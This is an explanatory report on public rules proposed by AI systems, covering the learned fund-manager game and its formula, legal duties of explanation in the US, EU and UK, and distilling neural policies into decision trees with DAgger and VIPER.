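# Public rules proposed by AI: making them understandable and what that costs in performance

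## Background: rules proposed by AI and what it means to understand them

An AI-proposed rule is a general rule for the public that an AI system found or drafted and that a public body may adopt. It might set how a city divides a hardship fund, how much tax people pay, or which defendants a court releases before trial. For decades, computers have applied rules written by officials. More recently, researchers have used AI to search for the rules themselves, and this search can produce a rule that performs well but that nobody can understand. A public body may then have to choose between the best-performing rule and a plainer one that people can understand.

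A game built by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities puts the two kinds of rule side by side. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, had four players live off a common fund that holds at most 200 units. Each round a "manager" divides the fund among the players. Each player keeps part of the share and puts back the rest, and whatever comes back grows by 40 per cent. In one version of the game the manager is a neural network. It takes in nine numbers (the four previous shares, the four amounts put back, the size of the fund), runs them through layers of arithmetic with thousands of learned constants and a memory of earlier rounds, and puts out five fractions, one for each player and one for what stays in the fund. In another version the manager is a formula:

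share of player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (cᵢ/C), where w = (R/200)²²

Here R is the size of the fund, cᵢ is what player i put back last round, and C is what all four players put back together. The portion w of the fund is shared equally, and the rest is divided in proportion to contributions. When the fund is full, w equals 1 and each player gets 50 units. When it holds 180 units, w is about 0.1, so a player who put back nothing gets about 4 units and one who put back half of the total gets about 86. The formula performed as well as the network in one experiment and somewhat worse than a retrained version in another.

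### How a machine arrives at a rule

Machine-learning researchers use the word "policy" more narrowly than governments do. They mean a mapping from situations to actions, such as a rule that sets the shares to pay out based on the size of the fund and the players' contributions. A learned policy is one that a system arrived at by training, and the objective is the quantity that training is designed to increase. For Koster and colleagues, the objective was the total that the four players kept over 40 rounds.

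Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system tries an action, receives a score, and adjusts itself so that actions that scored well become more likely. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) describes it as a balance between exploration (trying out what works) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). The system needs many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad, so researchers usually train it in a simulation rather than on people. Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games between people, trained networks to imitate those players, and had the manager practise on the imitations through 500,000 rounds of adjustment.

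Strictly, a learned policy is therefore one that works on simulated people. Here the imitations were good, and new human groups behaved much as the simulation had predicted. Simulations will not always predict behaviour this well. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, that models of human behaviour can perform quite poorly outside the conditions that produced their data.

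A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Training sets the constants in the chain but does not label them, which is one reason nobody can read a trained network the way they would read a by-law. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) traces the opacity of computational systems to three sources: owners keep them secret, they have too many parts for any one person to follow, and the patterns inside a trained model are inscrutable even to experts. Publication removes only the secrecy, so a government could publish every constant in the fund manager and its citizens would still not understand it.

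The inscrutability Lazar describes also matters in practice. People reading an ordinary rule assume that putting back more will never reduce their share, and that a small difference in the facts will usually make a small difference to the result. Both assumptions often fail for trained models, so people can't reliably predict their own result from a neighbour's.

Researchers can learn much about a network by studying its behavior from outside. Koster and colleagues fed theirs false figures for the size of the fund and found that it shared more equally when the reported fund was larger. They also noticed that players who put nothing back typically lost their share for one to five rounds and then received a generous offer. These findings led them to the formula, but they describe only how the network tends to behave, and the team still judged the network's policy hard to understand or explain.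 Tacchetti and colleagues call building systems that are both powerful and interpretable an unsolved problem, and say the conflict between the two goals may be fundamental.

### Optimisation and drafting

The fund manager was developed through optimisation, in which people state an objective and a system searches for the policy that scores best on it. The objective need not be money. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a network to divide the proceeds of a joint investment to win the votes of simulated players, and real players then preferred its policy to several standard ones. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) lists reinforcement-learning proposals for border controls, vaccination sites and resource allocation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement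 learning in network common-pool resource games*, studied the shared fund in a larger simulation, where each person belongs to several overlapping pools. They also restated the learned policy as simpler mixtures of equal and proportional shares. Tacchetti and colleagues place the field largely at the proof-of-concept stage and report that its practitioners do not consider such mechanisms ready for use.

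An official can also ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to draft a rule, as some US agencies have begun to do. The draft is in ordinary prose that anyone can read, but readers may not be able to tell where its contents came from. A 60-day threshold, for example, might come from the official's instructions, from a statute in the model's training data, or from no source that anyone can identify.

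Optimisation requires somebody to write down the objective. Mökander and Schroeder count this as its main benefit to democracy, since people can then argue about the objective, but the resulting rules may be unreadable. Drafting produces readable text without requiring anyone to state what the text is supposed to achieve.

*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares rules for a public-goods game that came from deliberation with rules that came from an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the candidates that score well. The search produced rules in plain English, but a readable rule can still fail to settle a case. One of them requires a player to punish anyone who contributed less than 10 tokens in the last round, at a cost of one token for each offender, but never to spend more than one token on punishment in a round. If two players fell short, the rule both requires and forbids punishing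 both, and it gives no way of choosing between them.

An AI system that designs a rule once also differs from one that decides each case. COMPAS, a commercial tool that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States, assesses one defendant at a time. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish such automation of routine decisions from the use of AI to optimise the policy behind them. A learned policy in a network is harder to classify, because adopting it means running the network on every case from then on. Once the formula for the fund is written down, by contrast, a clerk with a calculator could apply it without AI. The hardest case to classify is Mökander and Schroeder's own thought experiment, in which an AI system keeps revising a country's taxes as it observes how taxpayers respond, so there is never a finished rule to publish.

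### Seeing a rule, applying it, and knowing the reasons for it

People who ask to understand a rule may want to see it, to work out what it requires of them or gives them in their own case, or to know why the authorities chose it. They can easily get one of these without the others.

Suppose a benefits agency publishes its rule as a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and the tree has 2,000 branches. Everyone can see the rule, and a claimant can in principle trace her own path through it, which takes only eleven questions if the tree is evenly balanced. But if she wants to know whether she would lose the benefit by working an extra shift on Saturdays, moving to her sister's flat, or doing both, she has to start again for each case. She cannot keep the whole rule in mind or see which facts matter, so it is nearly useless for planning her life.

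A 30 mph sign is the reverse, because any driver can apply it but it comes with no reasons. There may be a school nearby, or the council may have copied the limit from the next street. An online calculator would give the claimant her answer without showing her the rule.

People can also be given a reason for a rule without being told the rule. In their later experiments, Koster and colleagues gave players a written description of the manager. Those playing under the formula read how it worked, but not why it had been chosen. Those playing under the network read only that it aimed to let all players make as much money as possible. That is a decent goal, but knowing it doesn't help a player work out the next offer.

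A rule is legible if the people bound by it can work out from its published text what it requires or gives in their own case. Reasons are the issuer's justification for adopting the rule or for deciding a case. A rule can be legible without revealing its reasons. For example, the fund formula uses an exponent of 22 because that value scored best with simulated players, but nobody could learn that by reading the formula. Having good reasons for a rule does not make it legible either.

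### Why legibility matters

The classic account comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In his story, retold in Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), a ruler called Rex tries to make law and fails in eight ways, each of which shows something that law needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) lists these requirements: rules should be general, public, prospective (laid down before the conduct they govern), coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act in line with the rules they have declared.

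A trained network meets more of the requirements on this list than one might expect. The fund manager is general, because it is built so that if two players swap places, their shares swap too. It is stable once training stops, and it is deterministic, so the same history always produces the same offers. Its owners could make it public. However, it plainly fails on clarity. The obvious remedy is a summary in plain words, but that endangers the last item on the list, because the summary becomes the declared rule while the network remains the rule in operation, and the two may differ.

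A description can misstate a rule even when the rule is a formula. Koster and colleagues told players that when there was a lot in the fund, the manager would tend to give to everyone, however little they had put back. Most people would call 150 units out of 200 a lot. At that level, the formula shares out less than 0.2% of the fund equally, and a player who put back nothing gets almost nothing. Any description of a rule can differ from it in this way, which is the argument for making the operative rule simple enough to publish as it stands.

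Fuller's demand for clarity has limits. Much modern law is technical, and people rely on lawyers to tell them what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes Montesquieu's view that despots favour simple laws and that legal complexity can protect people, as well as Fuller's own caution that enacted general rules do not suit every task of government. These are reasons not to equate legibility with brevity. They offer weaker support for using an unreadable network as law, because relying on lawyers works only if lawyers can form a reliable picture of the law, and they can understand a trained network little better than their clients can.

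People who cannot work out a rule lose the ability to plan, which is the benefit that writers on the rule of law mention most. They also lose a way to catch mistakes. A player who expected 86 units under the formula but gets 4 can redo the sum and ask whether somebody recorded her contribution as zero. Under the network, she cannot tell whether the 4 units are an error or the policy's actual result.

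Democratic control is harder to assess. Lazar argues that power over a community is legitimate only if its reasonably competent members can determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority, and that the public at large is therefore owed explanations. Approving a rule's objective is not the same as approving what the rule does to pursue it, because an optimiser gives no weight to anything the objective leaves out. This limits an argument that could support public control of the objective alone, which is Mökander and Schroeder's point that few citizens understand tax policy but everyone can join an argument about what taxes are for. Tacchetti and colleagues mention a simulated planner, the AI Economist, whose objective rewarded equality but whose tax rates were highest for people on low incomes, a result readers could object to because they could read the rates.

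Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right to have algorithmic decisions explained is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly aimed. Their argument may hold for individual decisions, but it is a weak objection to legible rules, because a person who can work out her own result from the published text has less need for an explanation.

An official who receives a learned policy as a proposal has to check the law first, because it may already exclude a rule that nobody can explain. The next step is distillation, which means fitting a simpler model, such as a tree, a formula or a point score, to reproduce what the learned policy does. The official can then measure how much performance is lost to legibility by comparing the best legible rule with the reference policy, the best-performing one available with no limit on complexity. Only a trial with people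 can show whether they can follow the simpler text. People can also game a rule they can follow, by changing their behaviour or the facts they report just enough to get a better result, so the official has to check for that before the text is final. Then the agency can write its reasons. Someone must also decide how much performance to give up, and who that should be cannot be determined from the measurements.

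## Establishing what explanation the law requires

An agency that turns a learned policy into a public rule may have to explain it at three points. It may have to justify the general rule when it adopts it. The published text has to give people notice of what the rule is. When the agency applies the rule against a particular person, that person may have a right to know how the rule produced the result. Courts check different things at each point, and an agency can satisfy them at one and fail at the others.

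The US Supreme Court drew the constitutional line between general rules and individual decisions in two Denver tax cases. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), it required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged, plot by plot, for paving a street. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), it denied a hearing to an owner who objected when the state raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects everyone, people are protected by their power over those who make it. The Constitution therefore gives an individual little claim to an explanation of a general rule, and any duty to justify one has to come from somewhere else.

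### Reasons for the rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to explain their rules. Under the ordinary procedure, an agency publishes a proposal, accepts comments from anyone, and issues the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The statement is seldom concise because courts expect agencies to answer significant comments, and for a contested rule it can run to hundreds of pages.

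The Act exempts rules about grants and benefits from this procedure, and the exemption would clearly cover a federal hardship fund. Congress has overridden the exemption for some programmes, and the Department of Health and Human Services voluntarily waived it from 1971 until 2025. Courts must still set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", so an agency that skips the comment period needs reasons it can show to a judge.

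Under SEC v. Chenery Corp. (1943), a court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares into stock of the new company. The Commission said the courts' own rules on fiduciaries required this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and it would not uphold the order on grounds the Commission had never adopted. The Commission then reached the same result by relying on its own judgement of the statute's purpose, and the Court upheld it in 1947. So an agency that loses because of its reasons may adopt the same rule again with better ones, but its lawyers can't supply those reasons for it in court.

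Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983) concerns how good an agency's reasons must be. Federal regulators had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. They withdrew the requirement after it became clear that manufacturers would nearly always choose automatic belts that owners could detach, which made the safety benefit uncertain. All nine justices found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the resulting test, an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. It fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence or is too implausible to accept. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* argues that an agency relying on an AI system may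 be unable to tell which factors the system considered, a difficulty that arises when the agency writes its reasons.

Neither case requires a rule to be readable. The agency owes its statement to the public, and anyone the rule injures can usually sue, but the judge examines how the agency got from the evidence to its choice. An agency could defend a very complex rule by explaining why the complexity was worthwhile. It could also lose in court over a simple rule if it didn't explain how the evidence supported it.

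The duty also does not bind every issuer. If Congress enacted the fund formula as a statute, it would not have to state its reasons. The Supreme Court said in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993) that most economic and social legislation needs only a reasonably conceivable set of facts that could justify it, whether or not the legislators had those facts in mind. States have their own administrative procedure acts, which vary and often do not cover city councils. An official should therefore establish who will issue the rule before working out what reasons it needs.

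The EU goes further in one respect, because Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires its institutions to state reasons for all their legal acts, including legislation. The Court of Justice checks whether the statement explains the institution's reasoning clearly enough for those affected to understand it and for the Court to review the act. The standard is light for general measures. Since Beus (1968), the Court has accepted a statement that gives only the situation that led to the measure and the measure's objectives. It has said that requiring specific reasons for each technical choice would be excessive if the essential objective is clear. An EU regulation containing the fund formula would have to state why the fund should stay full and why contributions should count, but probably not why the exponent is 22. The Court can annul an act solely because the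 stated reasons are inadequate, even if better reasons existed. Article 296 binds EU institutions, so a national ministry adopting a national rule has to look to national law.

English law may require very little explanation. The common law recognises no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, as the House of Lords confirmed in ex parte Doody (1993), but it makes exceptions where fairness demands them. The Lords found one in Doody because the Home Secretary had set prisoners' minimum terms without telling them why. In 2017 the Supreme Court found another, after Dover's council approved a large development in protected countryside against its own officers' advice. Both rulings concerned particular decisions, and the argument for a common-law duty to explain a general rule is weaker still. However, ministers normally lay an explanatory memorandum before Parliament with new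 regulations, and particular statutes may require reasons. If an authority gives no reasons and every known fact points towards a different choice, a court may also infer that it had no reason for the choice it made.

### Clarity of the text

A government may not punish people under a rule they could not have understood, even if it had good reasons for the rule. In Connally v. General Construction Co. (1926), an Oklahoma statute required contractors on public works to pay at least "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality" or face fines and jail. Workers in the same trade earned different amounts, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Supreme Court struck the provision down because people "of common intelligence" would have to guess at its meaning. This requirement, called the vagueness doctrine, protects anyone whom a legislature's or agency's rules might penalise. In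 Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972), the Court gave another reason for the doctrine, that vague rules leave police, judges and juries to make policy case by case.

How clear a rule must be depends on what it does to people. Courts demand the most clarity from rules that impose criminal penalties or limit speech. They tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, as the Supreme Court explained in Hoffman Estates v. Flipside (1982), partly because businesses can be expected to consult the law in advance and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. The vagueness doctrine barely applies, if at all, to a rule that only distributes money and forbids nothing.

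Agencies face a related limit when they enforce technical regulations. In General Electric Co. v. EPA (1995), the Environmental Protection Agency had fined the company $25,000 for the way it recycled a solvent contaminated with toxic chemicals. The appeals court found the agency's reading of its regulations permissible but threw out the fine, because a company reading them in good faith could not have identified that reading with reasonable certainty.

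Courts developed the vagueness doctrine to deal with indeterminate words such as "current" and "locality", not with complicated rules. It fits a published neural network awkwardly, because the network is exact but a person of common intelligence could only guess at what it forbids. The government would argue that technical regulations routinely assume people will get expert advice. That argument is weak for a trained network, which experts can read little better than laypeople can.

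A government that also published a calculator would have a better case, because people could enter the facts of a planned action and get a definite answer before acting.

The European Court of Human Rights set much the same standard in Sunday Times v. United Kingdom (1979). A law must be accessible, and precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of an action, "if need be with appropriate advice". Rules that laypeople cannot follow alone can therefore meet this standard.

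Courts are much less willing to accept rules that differ from what the government has published. In 2005 security staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave an aircraft because he was carrying tennis racquets. The EU's list of prohibited articles was in an unpublished annex, and in 2009 the Court of Justice held that the list could not bind individuals. In the UK, the Home Office's published policy presumed in favour of releasing foreign prisoners awaiting deportation, but officials followed a secret policy of detaining nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held the detentions unlawful in Lumba (2011). An agency that uses a neural network and publishes a plain-language summary of it therefore risks acting unlawfully if the network's decisions differ from the summary.

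The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires US federal agencies to write clearly in documents that people need to obtain benefits, file taxes or comply with federal requirements. The Act does not cover regulations, and it cannot be enforced in court. Government guidance applies it to the preamble that explains a regulation, so agencies must write the preamble plainly even though the Act exempts the regulation itself. Executive Order 12866 (1993) instructed agencies to make regulations simple and easy to understand, but it also gives nobody a right to sue.

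### Explanation to the person affected

A person has a much stronger claim to an explanation once an agency applies its rule to them. The best-known American case about an algorithm comes from Houston, where the school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, and SAS divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A ratio of 2 or more put a teacher "well above" average, and one below −2 "well below". In 2012 the district made low growth a ground for ending contracts and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

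Teachers with a contract have a property interest in their jobs, so the Constitution's guarantee of due process applied. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas used an existing test for dismissals, which requires the employer to give the cause "in sufficient detail" for the teacher to show any error. SAS kept its algorithms secret even from the school district, which did not audit the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores. The teachers' expert also tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

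Mistakes were hard to correct as well as to find. The district had told teachers that changing one person's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everybody else's scores. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, reprints the passage in which the judge called this "house-of-cards fragility". The fund formula also makes each person's share depend on other people, but only through the size of the fund and the sum of contributions. If the manager publishes both totals, any player can redo the calculation.

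The judge separated the question of whether a score was accurate from whether it measured good teaching. Under the opinion's definition, a score is accurate if the vendor calculated it correctly from the right data. The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim about accuracy, as Courthouse News reported. The teachers lost on whether the scores measured good teaching, because the Constitution requires only a rational link between a rule and its goal, and an imprecise measure can meet that standard. They also lost the argument that the system was too vague to show them how to improve. Midpage's *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) cites a 2016 Tennessee ruling that similarly upheld a value-added model as rational.

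The Houston opinion is weaker legal authority than its fame suggests. One trial-level judge held that the claim deserved a trial, and the parties settled in October 2017 without one. The district agreed not to end contracts based on scores that teachers could not verify. According to the American Federation of Teachers, this ended the practice in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

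The opinion also objected to secrecy rather than complexity. Education Week (2017) reported the teachers' complaint that they could not see how their scores were calculated or check them. Had SAS published its code and data, a union statistician might have reproduced the scores, and the due process claim would have been much harder to win. The judge did not think the company had to give up its secrets. If an agency's policy depends on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy without forcing disclosure.

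Arkansas also lost in court over an algorithm, but on different grounds. Nurses had used their own judgement to set weekly home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2016 the state began setting the hours with an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to a long questionnaire. The Regulatory Review gives the example of an amputee who lost hours because the record showed no "foot problems". Litigation revealed that the software also failed to account for some problems caused by diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy. No recipient could have found these errors from a letter announcing a cut.

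In a federal suit, Jacobs v. Gillespie, recipients argued that Arkansas's notices had not explained the cuts. The state's Supreme Court relied on a simpler ground in Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (2017). It upheld a temporary order against the system because the department had probably failed to give proper public notice of the new method when adopting the rule. A trial judge made the ban permanent on the same ground in 2018. That ground did not prevent Arkansas from adopting an equally complex method after announcing it properly. A federal judge in Idaho went further in K.W. v. Armstrong (2016), holding that the formula behind disabled adults' care budgets was itself arbitrary because the state had built it on unreliable data.

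The decision went against each of these claimants. Pasquale and Malgieri argue in *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* that due process requires grounds for adverse action that a human being can understand, and that a chatbot's plausible explanation does not provide them if the score was reached by other means. They would still let agencies use unexplained scores to speed up awards to the neediest claimants, outside the ordinary procedure. This seems right for a benefit that everyone who qualifies will eventually get, but it works less well for a fixed fund, where moving one applicant up the list moves another down.

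European law gives individuals a more explicit right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and entitles the person concerned to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase requires. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The assessment company told her only that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

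A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought the person assessed should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data it used and can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.

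The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For the shared fund, such an explanation could read, "Had you put back as much as the other three players together, you would have received 86 units instead of 4." Most people would get more from that sentence than from an expression with a 22nd power in it. But the operator of a neural network can produce the same kind of sentence by changing the inputs and running the network again. The judgment therefore requires an intelligible explanation but not an intelligible rule. The operator's difficulty is the word "actually", because a few such comparisons may be true of one applicant and still give a false impression of the principles at work, particularly if small changes in other facts would have reversed the result.

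Trade secrets do not override the right to an explanation either. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the individual may see. National law cannot exclude all trade secrets from disclosure in advance, as an Austrian statute had tried to do.

The GDPR's rule does not cover many public decisions because an official makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when a public body or company bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A person who suffers a legal or similarly significant effect, and considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand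 "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides this right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumers' organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 never applies when the GDPR right does. It also points to the complaint procedure in Article 85 as the way to act on an explanation that reveals a breach.

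On the face of the text, people have been able to rely on Article 86 since 2 August 2026, although recent amendments make the date harder to establish. That was the Act's general date of application, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, and the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave the same date for Article 86 before the amendments. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). It postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. However, the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

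Article 86 probably gives claimants little before December 2027, because the right applies only to high-risk systems and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Another reason is that, for high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act generally binds operators only if they later make significant changes to the design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring such systems into line. A claimant could reply that Annex III already exists and that the legislature chose not to postpone Article 86. An agency designing a rule now should assume that it will have to give these explanations during the rule's lifetime.

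Rewriting the policy as a formula can also mean the article no longer applies, since a clerk who applies the formula with a calculator is not using an AI system. This is less certain if software runs the formula. The Act's preamble excludes systems that execute rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a formula that an AI system found would not quite fit that description.

### How much complexity the law tolerates

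A government can be subject to all these duties and still write complicated rules, as existing law shows. In 2012 the US National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the tax authority, put the federal tax code at nearly four million words. In Schweiker v. Gray Panthers (1981), the Supreme Court described the Social Security Act as "among the most intricate ever drafted by Congress" and repeated another judge's remark that it was almost unintelligible to the uninitiated. The Court nevertheless upheld the disputed benefit regulations.

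Courts sometimes soften the consequences of complexity instead of forbidding it. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns and said he sincerely believed he owed nothing on his wages. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a genuine misunderstanding of the tax code, however unreasonable, was a defence to the criminal charge of wilfully evading tax, though Cheek still owed the tax. The Court explained that the growth of tax law had made it hard for the average citizen to know what the law required.

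Short rules can also be hard to apply. The US test for disability benefits is a sequence of questions, much like a small decision tree. Pasquale and Malgieri quote its opening steps: whether the claimant is doing substantial work, whether the impairment is severe and long-lasting enough, and whether it matches or equals one on an official list. Among about 1.04 million people who applied in one year, officials allowed 36 per cent of claims at first and 59 per cent in the end, so more than 200,000 people were initially refused benefits that they later received. Much of the difficulty comes from words like "severe", so the number of questions is a poor measure of how hard the test is to apply.

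People can challenge the tax code because they can work through it in pieces. An accountant can redo an assessment line by line, and a taxpayer can dispute one provision without understanding the rest. A trained network has no provisions to dispute, but its operator can publish the constants, let people rerun their own cases and tell them what would have changed the result. That might satisfy the Houston test and Dun & Bradstreet, but people could still challenge only the inputs and the arithmetic, not the meaning of any term.

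Under these duties, an agency cannot safely buy a secret model and dismiss people on scores that nobody outside the vendor can check. It also cannot publish one rule and apply another, answer a request for an explanation with a page of algebra, or wait for a lawsuit before deciding why it adopted the rule. It would be hard to defend fining people under a network whose limits they could not discover in advance. The duties still allow many complex rules, including some that are far from legible.

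A legible rule is nevertheless the easiest way to meet several of the duties at once, since the same text gives notice, lets people check their results and provides most of an individual explanation. It does not help meet the duty to give reasons. The specification below lists what a designer must do to meet each duty.

| Duty | Holder: who owes it, and to whom | Content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
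| Reasons for a US federal regulation | The agency, to the public | Reasons recorded at adoption that connect the evidence to the choice and deal with important alternatives; a statement of basis and purpose where the ordinary procedure applies | A court sets the rule aside or sends it back; the agency may adopt it again with better reasons |
| Reasons for an EU legal act | The EU institution, to those affected and the reviewing court | The situation that led to the act and its objectives; usually no separate reasons for each technical choice | The Court of Justice annuls the act |
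| Reasons in English common law | No general duty; a public body may owe reasons to a particular person where fairness or a statute requires them | Enough to show why the body decided as it did | A court quashes the decision or orders reasons |
| Publication of the operative rule | The issuer, to everyone the rule binds | The published text matches the rule that officials or software apply | A court refuses to enforce the unpublished rule or holds its application unlawful |
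| Fair notice | The legislature or agency, to anyone it may penalise | People can tell in advance what the rule forbids, with expert advice if necessary; strictest for crimes and speech | A court strikes down the rule or cancels the penalty |
| US plain-language duties | Federal agencies, to the public | Plain forms, guidance and preambles; the Plain Writing Act exempts the regulation itself | None in court |
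| US due process for an individual | The public body, to a person losing a job, benefit or other protected interest | Grounds and data detailed enough to reveal an error, and a real chance to correct it | A court blocks the decision or the policy behind it |
| Explanation under the GDPR | The body responsible for a solely automated decision, to the person concerned | The data used and the principles actually applied, in concise and plain form; a formula alone is not enough | Complaint to the data protection authority, or court action |
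| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | The body using a listed high-risk system, to the person adversely affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision; in force on its face since 2 August 2026, with practical effect doubtful before 2 December 2027 | Complaint to the market surveillance authority, alongside any remedy in national law |

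## Turning a learned policy into a decision tree

Some official rules, such as the US disability test, already work much like decision trees, so a tree is a natural form to try when the proposed rule is a neural network that nobody can read.

Each question in a tree is a decision node, and each endpoint, which gives an action, is a leaf. The tree's depth is the most questions any case can require. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves and a tree of depth 5 at most 32, because each extra level doubles the maximum. Most questions compare a single fact with a threshold, as in "Did this person earn less than 28,000 francs last year?"

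The standard method for fitting a tree is CART (classification and regression trees). Its input is a table of the facts of each case and the correct action. It tries every fact and every threshold, keeps the question that best separates the cases by action, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. CART usually finds a good tree, but it often misses the best one of its size because it never revises an earlier question.

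### Copying the policy in rounds

In distillation, the "correct" action in the table is whatever the learned policy does. The procedure runs in a simulation, so no real person is subject to a draft tree:

1. Run the learned policy and record each situation it meets, together with the action it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these records.
3. Let the tree make the decisions instead, and record the situations that follow.
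4. Feed those situations to the learned policy and record what it would have done in each.
5. Add the new records to the old ones, fit a new tree, and go back to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the analyst keeps the tree that did best in testing. This is the DAgger (dataset aggregation) algorithm, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

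The first two steps alone may not be enough. Suppose the network managing the shared fund nearly always keeps it above 150 units. A tree fitted to its records will do well at that level. But if the tree is slightly too generous in a few early rounds, the fund may drop to 60 units, where the records contain hardly any cases. The tree's action there is little better than a guess, and a bad guess drains the fund further. Ross and his co-authors explained that simple copying fails because, after one mistake, the learner can face situations quite unlike those in the demonstration, and its errors compound. Step 4 supplies the missing cases. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says the main advantage of DAgger is that the expert teaches the learner to recover from its own past mistakes.

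The problem matters much less when a rule decides each person's case once and the decision doesn't affect later cases. For a rule that runs over time, an agency needs to be able to query the learned policy about new situations. A vendor's log of past decisions would allow only the first two steps.

### Why fidelity is not performance

DAgger treats every disagreement with the learned policy as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a car driving near the edge of a cliff, where some errors matter far more than others.

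A simple rule can have higher fidelity, meaning that it matches the learned policy in more cases, and still perform worse. Suppose a housing department has 100 tenants in arrears, and the learned policy correctly sends a letter to 90 of them and a caseworker to the other 10. Visiting a tenant who needed only a letter wastes 1 unit of money. Sending a letter to a tenant who needed a visit costs 50 units, because that tenant may become homeless. If the rule must be so simple that it treats everyone the same, sending everyone a letter matches the learned policy in 90 cases and loses 10 × 50 = 500 units. Visiting everyone matches it in only 10 cases but loses 90 × 1 = 90 units. A program that maximises fidelity will therefore choose to send everyone a letter, which is the much worse rule.

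Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this by weighting the records. Their algorithm, VIPER, follows the same rounds as DAgger but gives each situation s the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a now and following the learned policy afterwards, and V(s) is the total expected from following the learned policy from now on. If the policy picks the best action, the weight is the difference in Q between the best and worst available actions. VIPER then draws a new set of training cases in which situations with higher weights appear more often, and fits the tree to that set with CART. In the housing example, urgent tenants have a weight of 50 and the others a weight of 1. The 10 urgent tenants therefore make up about 85 per cent of the new set (500/590), and the tree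 fitted to it assigns everyone a visit.

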